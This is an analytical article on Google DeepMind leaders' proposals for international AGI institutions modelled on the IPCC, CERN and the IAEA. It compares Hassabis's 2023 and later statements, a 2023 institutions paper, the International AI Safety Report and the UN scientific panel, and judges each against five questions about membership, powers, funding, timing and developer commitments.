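# Google DeepMind leaders' proposals for international AGI institutions modelled on CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

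## The three model institutions and how to judge a proposal to copy them

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026. Since 2023 he has repeatedly called for international bodies to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Google DeepMind is trying to build. His models are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments; CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In July 2026 he published a more detailed plan, in which the United States would set up a standards body. He hopes this body would lead to shared international standards.

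According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2014. The laboratory develops Google's flagship AI model, Gemini, and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that Hassabis is now the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He is a Nobel Prize-winning scientist with long experience of the technology, but also a senior officer of a company that any new oversight body would have to supervise. He could be sincere and still propose what suits his employer, so the details of his proposals deserve close attention.

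AGI has no agreed definition. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the essay that sets out his July 2026 plan, describes it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and expects it within "a few short years". TIME (2025) contrasted his view with that of OpenAI, which defines AGI as technology that does most economically valuable tasks better than people can. Hassabis sets a scientific bar, and one test he has in mind is whether a system could arrive at general relativity with only the information that Einstein had. A system could plausibly take over most paid work well before it passed that test, so two governments that agreed to act "when AGI arrives" might act years apart if they used different definitions.

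A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* notes that this term also lacks a specific definition. Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests) that the new body would choose and regularly update. An official could apply that rule by running the tests and checking the scores. Nobody has an equivalent rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived, which leaves a gap in any proposal that depends on its arrival.

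### What the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA do

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the step that year, according to the IPCC's own history. Any country in the UN or the meteorological organisation may join, and 195 have done so (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to read the published research and report what it establishes, how certain the findings are and where experts differ. Thousands of others review the drafts. The IPCC does no research of its own. It influences climate talks but has no power to tell governments what to do about emissions. Its reports describe the risks and the likely effects of different responses, and governments choose among those responses.

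Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. CERN now has 25 member states, according to its *Our Member States* page. They contribute to its capital and operating costs and sit on the Council that makes its important decisions. CERN builds machines too expensive for any one country, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and more than 600 institutes and universities use its facilities. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, notes that CERN has historically concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards and benchmarks. Although CERN leads its field, it has no authority to inspect or restrain physics laboratories elsewhere.

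The IAEA was established on 29 July 1957. It had 181 member states in December 2025, and has a 35-country Board of Governors and about 2,500 staff (CNN, 2026). The Agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It cannot compel a state to obey. Its founding treaty, the Statute, allows it to take some measures of its own, such as suspending a member's privileges. For stronger measures it relies on the UN Security Council, which it notifies when a matter falls within the Council's competence (IAEA, 2016, Article III). The Council can then impose sanctions if its members agree.

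The IPCC assesses evidence, CERN does joint research and the IAEA checks compliance. Someone who asks for "a CERN for AI" wants governments to buy computers and hire researchers, while someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" wants inspectors with a right of access. Public discussion has often confused the two. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* described Hassabis's 2023 call as a wish for an "IPCC and CERN-like international body for the regulation of AI", although neither institution regulates anybody. Hassabis has himself moved between the models. By August 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), he was comparing the eventual role of his proposed standards body to the IAEA's.

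The choice of model also affects what Google DeepMind would have to accept. A panel that reads published research would require almost nothing of the company, but it would learn almost nothing that AI laboratories keep private. Chatham House argues that a joint laboratory for safety research would need privileged access to the most advanced commercial models and their training data, and that without a duty to share, it would depend on what developers chose to disclose. If governments instead built a joint laboratory to develop AGI itself, it would compete with Google DeepMind's main work or absorb it. A monitor would restrict the company most, because outsiders would decide what to examine and might decide what happened next.

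Chatham House concludes that no existing institution is a perfect analogue for AI, and it leaves open whether the IPCC, the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization would be a better model than CERN. That seems right as far as it goes, but a government can learn from a model's name only which job the speaker has in mind, and very little about how anyone would do it.

### Five questions for any proposal

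Hassabis has made many of his calls in interviews, where there is little room for detail. Speaking for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) just after an AI summit in Paris, he said of rules for AGI that "it has to be international", but he offered no specific recipe. Two months later, in an interview with Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he called for international standards on how developers build AI systems and how people use them. A minister who agreed with both statements would still not have known what to put in a treaty. Five questions separate a general wish from a proposal that a government could act on:

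- Who belongs? The members could be states, companies or both. The answer has to deal with the United States and China, where most of the leading AI laboratories are. Neither is a full member of CERN, so a literal copy of CERN's membership would leave both outside.
- What may the body do? It might publish assessments, run experiments, test models, inspect premises or forbid a release. Each of these needs different staff and a different legal basis.
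- Who pays? Governments, developers or donors could fund the body, and whoever does will have some hold over it.
- When does it start? A date will do, or a number of ratifications, or an event that outsiders can verify. "As we approach AGI" will not do, for want of a test.
- What must a developer give up? Candidates include researchers, computing power, early access to unreleased models and the freedom to choose a launch date. A promise to give something up becomes a commitment only when it is specific enough for others to recognise a breach.

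A vague proposal can still be useful. According to Chatham House, CERN began when Niels Bohr and other leading scientists pressed European governments for an international physics laboratory, and the governments then signed a convention. Nobody expects the first person to raise an idea to draft the treaty. The questions are a way to judge how close a proposal is to being a treaty. The fifth deserves particular attention when the proposer runs one of the companies concerned, because he can leave membership to the diplomats but knows better than they do what his own company could hand over.

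### The IAEA as a worked example

The IAEA has an answer to each question, mostly in the text of its Statute.

Only states can be members of the IAEA. Under Article IV of its Statute (IAEA, 2026), the initial members were states in the UN or its specialised agencies that signed within a ninety-day window. Later applicants need the approval of the General Conference, in which all members sit. Companies run many of the world's reactors, but the Agency deals with them through their governments. This arrangement would be harder to make work for AI, because private firms build most frontier models and may know more about them than governments do.

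The IAEA both helps states with nuclear research and checks up on them. Article II directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve military ends. CNN reports that an inspection in Libya in March 2023 found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were missing. Such checks, which the Agency calls safeguards, can rely on counting physical objects, so anyone who wants an IAEA for AI has to say what its inspectors would count.

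The IAEA's members fund its safeguards inspections, so a reactor operator does not hire its own inspector. Under the IAEA Statute, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), the Agency's expenses include the cost of safeguards, which members share on a scale that the General Conference fixes. The General Conference also approves the budget that the Board recommends or sends it back for changes.

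The IAEA's start was equally definite, because anyone could have followed the count of ratifications and known whether the Agency existed yet. States approved its Statute at UN headquarters on 23 October 1956, and it needed eighteen ratifications, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*. When the Agency came into existence about nine months later, 26 countries had ratified the Statute, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

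Joining the IAEA does not by itself open all of a country's nuclear sites to inspection. The Agency's safeguards cover its own projects and any other arrangements whose parties request them, so the heavier duties come from separate agreements that each state signs. Once a state has signed, its operators must keep records, admit inspectors and give up some secrecy, because their government has agreed to this on their behalf. Article III, which lists the Agency's functions, also requires it to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". A copy of the IAEA for AI would likewise need both an institution that states join and separate agreements that bind developers in those states, because membership alone would place no duties on the developers.

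A state can also withdraw its cooperation. The IAEA's Statute allows members to leave, and North Korea did so in 1994. Iran's president approved a law on 2 July 2025 to halt cooperation with the Agency, after US airstrikes on three Iranian nuclear facilities in June. Full answers to the five questions make it possible to build an institution and hold it to its terms, but they do not make it strong enough to stop a determined government. The IAEA lacks that strength too, so it would be unfair to demand it of Hassabis's proposals.

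### Acting after a call and acting because of it

Governments have done a good deal about AI since 2023, some of it close to what Hassabis had asked for. The timing alone doesn't show that he influenced them, as the weeks around his July 2026 essay illustrate.

Hassabis proposed that developers let the new body review their models for up to 30 days before release. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, the US government had already pressed laboratories to submit models a month ahead. If Washington later made a 30-day review compulsory, the resemblance would not show whether it was following Hassabis or hardening its own practice. Hassabis's own account suggests that a government decision helped prompt his proposal. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export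 order to freeze the most powerful models of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, and that Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

Hassabis was also one of several prominent people making similar proposals. IBTimes UK reported that Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, had urged an IPCC-like panel for AI shortly before Hassabis did in 2023. In 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) found that Hassabis and Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority. A government that adopts such a proposal may therefore have listened to any of these people or to none.

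Hassabis may still have influenced a government measure that came before his essay. He told reporters that he had briefed the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials for months before he published, and that the response was "very positive". If so, officials had heard the idea before the essay appeared. His account is evidence that he tried to persuade people, but only weak evidence that he succeeded, since he has every reason to sound encouraged.

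Better evidence of Hassabis's influence would come from the government's side. An official paper might cite his essay or a speech as the source of a provision. A minister might say that his advice changed a decision, although ministers also thank famous scientists out of courtesy. The best evidence would be minutes, consultation responses or successive drafts showing that his idea was absent from a text before he submitted it and appeared afterwards. Such a record comes closest to showing what officials would have done without him. Distinctive details can also help. Many people have asked for testing before release, but far fewer have asked for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of American securities brokers, as Hassabis did in July 2026. If a government copied that model, there would be more reason to suspect his influence than if it only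 began testing AI models.

Such records are often closed for years, and officials do not always write down who persuaded them. Hassabis may therefore have influenced them in private, but the absence of records does not justify saying that he did.

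## The 2023 proposals: Hassabis's three steps and his researchers' four institutions

Two sets of proposals for international AI institutions came out of Google DeepMind in 2023. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four possible institutions. Three of its authors worked for the company. In October, Hassabis outlined three institutions in an interview with the Guardian. He gave far less detail than the researchers but, unlike them, he ran the company and could have made commitments on its behalf.

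### Hassabis's three steps

Hassabis gave the interview shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. He said the international community had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI", according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023).

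Hassabis proposed building up oversight in stages. Governments would start with something like the IPCC, a panel that writes reports. Eventually he wanted a CERN "for AI safety", meaning an international effort to research safety rather than build AGI. Then "maybe", "one day", there would be an equivalent of the IAEA that audited AI systems. He was more tentative about the more powerful bodies.

The practical case for that order is that auditors need to know what to look for, so some of the science has to come first, and that governments can set up a scientific panel without asking any company for access. The order also suited Google DeepMind, because the one body that could have interfered with its work came last and had no date. Hassabis's comments to the Guardian are consistent with either motive.

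His preference for scientific bodies matched how he talked about AI that week. At an event in Toronto on 24 October, he said developers should use "the scientific method" instead of moving fast and breaking things, according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). He also complained that the way the field was advancing seemed "more like the wild west".

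Public Policy Forum's summary of the Guardian interview left out the order of Hassabis's steps. It described a body akin to the IPCC that would "monitor" the development of AI, so readers could easily have thought he wanted AI companies supervised straight away, although he had put auditing last.

None of the three parts was new by October; Hassabis's contribution was to put them in sequence. Suleyman and Schmidt had already called for an IPCC-like panel. In August, Ho (2023) noted in a short summary with the same title as the paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, that the UN Secretary-General had discussed a body inspired by the IAEA, and that the chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce had once proposed an AI project modelled on CERN.

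### Who wrote the July paper, and for whom

Eleven people wrote the paper. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an OpenAI contractor. The others included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, and academics at Oxford, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford. They had presented early work at a seminar in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release brought AI to wide public attention, so the project was not simply a reaction to the calls of 2023.

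Google DeepMind publicly associated itself with the paper, which Ho (2023) called "our latest paper" in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* on the company's website. A post titled *DeepMind* on the OECD's AI policy site attributed the paper to the company and left out the collaborators. The paper's acknowledgements thank Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, for discussion and input, but they also thank Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

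The paper is a piece of research that Google DeepMind published and promoted, not a statement of company policy. Eight of the eleven authors worked elsewhere, and the paper does not say that Google DeepMind endorses any of the institutions. It sets out options and the difficulties of each, without claiming that its way of dividing up the work is the most promising. The paper shows that people inside the company had thought about these institutions in some depth, but the company would not be breaking a promise if it later opposed all four.

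### Starting from the jobs

Ho cautioned in the company's post that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, though the analogies were a useful start. The paper therefore begins with the jobs that might need doing internationally, then covers the sorts of institution that could do them.

Ho and colleagues give several reasons why national governments might not be able to manage advanced AI alone. People can use or misuse an AI product far from the country where it was built, so a state that regulates its own developers is still exposed to products built elsewhere. A government may also hesitate to regulate because it fears falling behind a rival. And many countries lack the money, computing power or trained people to benefit from advanced AI without help.

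From these problems the researchers derived eight jobs. Four concern science and technology: researching safety, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The researchers then looked for existing international efforts at each job. They found several bodies working on consensus, including the OECD and the G7, and two international standards organisations working on AI norms. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The researchers listed no existing efforts to monitor compliance.

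This is a better way to design an institution than copying a famous one. It also showed that Hassabis's three steps left out the task of spreading access to AI, and it split the IAEA's role into parts that different bodies could take on at different times.

### A commission to establish the science

The Commission on Frontier AI corresponds to Hassabis's first step. It would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI could do, what dangers it posed and how governments might manage them. Its precedents are the IPCC, its biodiversity equivalent (IPBES) and the panel that assesses ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues thought such a body could help because experts disagreed so widely, including about whether AI could threaten human survival. Governments might have to act before any harm was visible, which would be hard without a shared account of where AI was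 heading.

The paper identified two main obstacles to an AI commission. One was that AI risk had little research behind it, while the IPCC can draw on a large and mature science. For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Unlike the IPCC, an AI commission might have to stimulate the research it was meant to summarise, by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and agreeing on a common vocabulary.

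Politics was the other obstacle. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, no established discipline would hold national interests in check. To manage such interests, the IPCC has state representatives and scientists go through key documents line by line, making only changes that agree with the underlying scientific report. This gives the documents legitimacy, but seems poorly suited to a field in which a model can be out of date within a year.

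The paper concluded that the commission's aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a broadly representative commission might fail to reach consensus. It suggested that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up better. Three months before Hassabis called for an IPCC-like body, the easiest of his three steps, researchers at his own company had questioned whether one would work.

### An organisation to set standards and perhaps check them

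The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries implement them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues looked mainly to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as models for standard setting. They brought in the IAEA only when discussing monitoring.

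The researchers describe a range of monitoring, from light to intrusive. In the lightest form, participants would report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. Developers might, for example, register their large training runs, the computations that produce a model. A stronger form would have international officials check that each country had suitable rules and, in some cases, that it enforced them, as the aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies do. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres, which the researchers call partly analogous to IAEA safeguards. They expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

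Hassabis had named only the IAEA, the strongest option in this range. The milder options matter because governments could have started on them without waiting for "one day". Standards were missing from his 2023 list but became the core of the plan he published in July 2026.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" first raises the concern that this organisation may be too slow, because countries usually take years to agree on a standard and AI changes faster than that. The paper suggests that the states at the frontier of AI might deal with urgent risks among themselves, then bring in others where long-term consensus matters. A small group decides more easily but may find it harder to recruit the countries it left out.

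Getting states to take part is harder still. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" suggests offering members access to AI technology or computing power that others would not receive. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. A treaty limiting what states themselves could develop would be even harder to achieve, since each would fear that the others were cheating and that inspectors would steal its secrets. There is some hope for verification, according to the paper, because advanced AI requires so much computing power that a large training run is difficult to hide, and because automated checks might confirm compliance while revealing little else. But the paper also notes that negotiations over verification were difficult for the Chemical Weapons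 Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention.

The organisation would also have to decide which AI systems to cover. Billions of people already used AI in some form, and most of it did not call for international control. A rule aimed at the frontier would need constant revision, because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available. The authors cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that is right, a monitor that starts late will have many more developers to watch than one that starts early, a drawback of leaving auditing until last that Hassabis did not mention.

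### A collaborative to share the technology

The Frontier AI Collaborative, which had no counterpart in Hassabis's list, would be a partnership between governments and companies. It would acquire or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. A private developer may neglect a small language, charge more than poor users can pay, or restrict access so tightly that nobody can adapt the model to local needs. The main precedents are Gavi, which funds vaccines and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Ho and colleagues also mention the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed after the Second World War to hold dangerous nuclear technology.

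The researchers also suggest more speculative uses for the Collaborative. Countries might accept stricter rules in return for a share of its technology. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own could make falling behind in a race less alarming for any one state, and it could use its systems defensively, for instance to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Access to AI would achieve little in a country without the schools, networks and businesses to use it, and "International Institutions for Advanced AI" leaves open whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes. The most useful systems are also likely to be general-purpose, which means they could help attackers too. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had accepted a set of rules. Either condition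 would reduce its membership, and a broad coalition was supposed to be its strength.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" assigns the development of frontier AI to the Collaborative and safety research to a separate body modelled on CERN. Later calls for "a CERN for AI" could mean either kind of institution.

### A project for safety research

The AI Safety Project comes closest to what Hassabis called a CERN for AI safety. It is modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring together leading researchers, give them engineers and computing power, and obtain access to advanced models through agreements with the developers. The researchers would work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

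Ho and colleagues did not insist that governments run the project, because companies and civil society groups held much of the expertise. They expected the American and British governments, the AGI laboratories and civil society groups to take the lead. Membership would need to broaden so that other countries would trust the findings and act on them. To attract members, the project could license its commercially valuable inventions to them cheaply, while making its safety findings public.

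One drawback is that the project might pull safety researchers away from the companies building the models. Researchers may do better work close to the systems they study, and a company with no safety experts of its own would be worrying. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" suggests that people could hold posts at both the project and a company.

The other problem is access, and the paper's discussion of it comes closest to naming what Google would have to give up. An outside researcher with full access could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, or learn enough to build a similar one. Weights are among a laboratory's most valuable assets, so the paper predicts that companies would resist. It also distinguishes between the levels of access that different researchers need. Those who design safety tests can often work by sending a model questions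 and studying its answers. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but may not need the latest and most sensitive model.

Google DeepMind could have acted on that distinction without waiting for a treaty, for instance by offering an international project the weights of an older model. Ho, writing for the company, treated access as an open question and noted that the project could struggle to secure it "from all relevant developers". That is a fair worry, since no company wants to be the only one to grant access. But a laboratory that wanted such a project could at least have stated what it would contribute if its rivals contributed too.

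### The interview and the paper against the five questions

The table sets out how far the interview and the paper answer the five questions.

| Question | Hassabis, October 2023 | Ho and colleagues, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | No members named | A different mix for each institution, from scientific experts with broad geographic representation to partnerships of states and companies |
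| What may the body do? | Report on the science, then research safety, then perhaps audit | Eight jobs divided among four institutions, with several degrees of monitoring |
| Who pays? | No answer | Member states and development programmes for the Collaborative; no budgets for any of the four |
| When does it start? | An order, but no dates or triggers | No dates, triggers or order |
| What must a developer give up? | Nothing specific | Access to models, perhaps some researchers' time, and possibly secrecy about training runs and data centres |

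The paper covers membership and powers in much more detail than the interview, which only names three institutions and an order in which to try them. An official could have used the paper to draft terms of reference for any of its four proposed bodies and to anticipate the arguments about them.

The interview is slightly more specific about timing, because Hassabis said what should come first. Ho and colleagues did not rank their institutions, but they thought some could combine. The Commission might add a research arm, or the Safety Project might gradually take on summarising the science. Neither source identifies an event that would oblige anyone to begin.

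Funding is a weak point in both proposals. The Safety Project would need "exceptional" computing power, and the researchers noted that staying at the frontier of AI takes significant funding. A government deciding whether to join would want to know roughly how much money the project would need and whether companies would contribute.

The most useful part of the comparison is the paper's discussion of what developers must give up. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" explains why a laboratory might refuse access to its models and how partial access could work, but it sets no minimum that a developer would have to provide and no penalty for refusing. Neither the paper nor the interview contains a commitment to give access.

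### How Hassabis's list had changed by 2025

Hassabis was less hopeful about cooperation by February 2025, when he attended the AI Action Summit in Paris. In 2023 he had cited climate change as a lesson for governments, but now he cited it as a reason to expect failure. "Just look at climate," he told Axios. "There seems to be less cooperation." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué on AI safety, even though critics already considered it weak because it had no enforceable commitments. Hassabis wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to help make the rules, but he did not return to his three steps.

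A new version of the list appeared that April. According to Ibon (2025), in *AGI by 2035?*, Hassabis now wanted countries to share a research hub for AGI, modelled on CERN, and to set up a watchdog similar to the IAEA. Some accounts say he also proposed a UN-like umbrella body above the other two, but Ibon does not mention it.

If Ibon's account is accurate, the list had changed considerably in eighteen months. The IPCC-like panel was gone. The CERN-like body was now about AGI rather than AI safety, though Ibon's wording does not make clear whether it would build AGI or only study it. The monitor, previously a "maybe, one day" idea, was now proposed alongside the research hub. That would be a bolder proposal than the 2023 one, and a more awkward one for Google if the hub was to build AGI.

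There is little evidence for this version, however. Ibon cites Hassabis's interviews with 60 Minutes, TIME and the Economic Times, but does not link the proposal to any of them or date it. In the interview that Perrigo published in TIME two days later, Hassabis names neither CERN nor the IAEA, though TIME condensed the conversation, so he may have said more than it printed. The April 2025 list is therefore best treated as a secondhand report of his views and given less weight than the three steps he gave the Guardian.

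Hassabis's comments to Perrigo help explain why he might want both a research body and a monitor. His two main worries were that people or rogue states would use AI for harm and that developers would lose control of systems as these became more autonomous. He thought the risks of losing control were still unknown and that researchers needed to measure them before the systems arrived. Joint research addresses that need, while a monitor could help keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. He also said that cooperation between companies and between researchers mattered, as well as between countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI", but he did not explain what Google would do to bring it about.

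In June 2025 Hassabis said that the world needed more international cooperation on AI regulation but that this was "difficult" to achieve "in today's geopolitical context", according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). At Davos in January 2026 he still called scientific collaboration on the approach to AGI his "dream" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

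## The IPCC-like panel and the panels governments created

Governments have come closer to creating the scientific panel than either of the other two institutions Hassabis listed in 2023. They have set up two such bodies, a group of experts who write the International AI Safety Report and a panel within the United Nations. Like the IPCC, both assess research and leave the decisions to governments. But governments also play a large part in producing the IPCC's reports, and they have a smaller part in the work of the two AI bodies.

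### How the IPCC produces a report

Governments agree on the scope of an IPCC assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. In Britain, an office in the energy department nominates national experts, as the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* explains. The elected leaders, known as the Bureau, then select the authors. They can also choose people whom observer organisations suggest or whose publications they know, and authors may come from industry (IPCC, 2024).

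IPCC authors assess published research in drafts that go through several rounds of comment, and separate Review Editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments (IPCC, 2021). Experts whom the Bureau did not choose can take part as reviewers.

At the end of an IPCC assessment, governments accept the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without debating its wording, but approve the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors may then change the full report only to make minor corrections or keep it consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024).

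This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the result. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes delegates from 195 nations spending a week on one summary in 2023. Large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message, but they also agreed to the final text.

The IPCC's process is also slow. For a special report on a single topic, climate change and cities, the IPCC scheduled the first meeting of lead authors for March 2025 and government approval for March 2027. The two years between include three more author meetings, a review by experts, a joint review by experts and governments, and a final eight weeks for governments to study the summary.

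AI would change considerably in that time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for two years, by the time governments approved a summary, leading systems could complete such tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as when the authors first met. The authors could revise their drafts during those two years, but any new evidence would still have to be reviewed.

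The IPCC's reliance on published work would also be a problem for an AI panel. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, but private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 and decide how much outsiders learn about those models. A panel that followed the IPCC's rule strictly could assess only what those firms, or researchers with access to their models, had chosen to publish.

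### The proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety

A more detailed design for an IPCC-like body appeared on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) summarises the design and was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. None of its seven authors was writing for Google. They included Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, who had since left Google and co-founded Inflection, another AI company; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Eric Schmidt, who had run Google until 2011; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

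The panel would have dealt only with safety and security, and would have had no power to regulate or make policy. It would have reported regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, what dangers they posed and when they might reach particular milestones. It would also have helped to develop ways of measuring things where researchers had not agreed on any. That goes beyond the IPCC's work, but it makes sense for a field in which, as Ho and colleagues had pointed out in July, there was still little research to summarise.

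Suleyman and colleagues also wanted the panel to be less political than the IPCC. Their design principles call for independence from political interference and give governments no part in approving the text. This would save time, but governments can more easily ignore a report they had no say in. Suleyman and colleagues seem to have seen this problem, because they listed "achieving broad international buy-in" among the matters still to settle. They also left open the panel's long-term funding and governance, and gave no start date.

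Unlike Hassabis in his interview, they proposed an answer to the problem of company secrets. The panel would protect corporate intellectual property so well that all the major developers would be comfortable sharing detailed information with it. Sharing would still have been voluntary, and Amodei signed the proposal without specifying anything that Anthropic would share. His signature therefore committed the company to no more than Hassabis's words had committed Google.

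### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a report, led by Yoshua Bengio, instead of founding an organisation of this design. According to the encyclopaedia article *International AI Safety Report*, 30 nations commissioned the report and 96 experts produced its first edition. That edition came out on 29 January 2025, just under fifteen months after Bletchley and in time for the Paris summit. A "Key Update" on the implications of newer AI capabilities followed in October 2025.

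The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. According to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), Australia sent a research director from its national science agency, and the second edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

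The procedure therefore keeps the IPCC's government nominations, though for advisers rather than authors, and drops government approval. Skipping approval is probably why an update could follow the first edition within nine months, and a second edition four months after that. It also means that a minister who dislikes a finding has not already agreed to it. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a field that moves as fast as AI, provided that the work stays funded and governments keep reading it.

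The report is also narrower than the IPCC's assessments. It covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, much as Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to do. Questions important to poorer countries, such as access to computing power or AI's poor performance in their languages, fit better within the wider remit the UN chose for its panel.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel took longer to create. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its recommendations included an international scientific panel, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, member states promised to create one. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

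The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and each must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, and may also write shorter briefs on particular topics. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Military AI is outside the panel's remit. Voluntary contributions fund the panel, and the UN must make them public. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in 2027. The resolution does not oblige companies to give the panel information.

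Countries did not openly disagree over the resolution, and the UN General Assembly recorded no vote on it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States asked for a vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it could have asked for one on this resolution too.

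Washington had hardened its position by the time the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. Guterres had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close ties to state institutions. Newsday noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

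Inquirer Plus reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, also said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the choice of members lacked transparency. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no authority over AI. It makes more sense as a warning about what might come later, including from the annual UN meeting on AI governance that the same resolution created. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has rejected the panel. The IPCC's procedure is meant to prevent such rejections by giving reluctant governments a say in the text.

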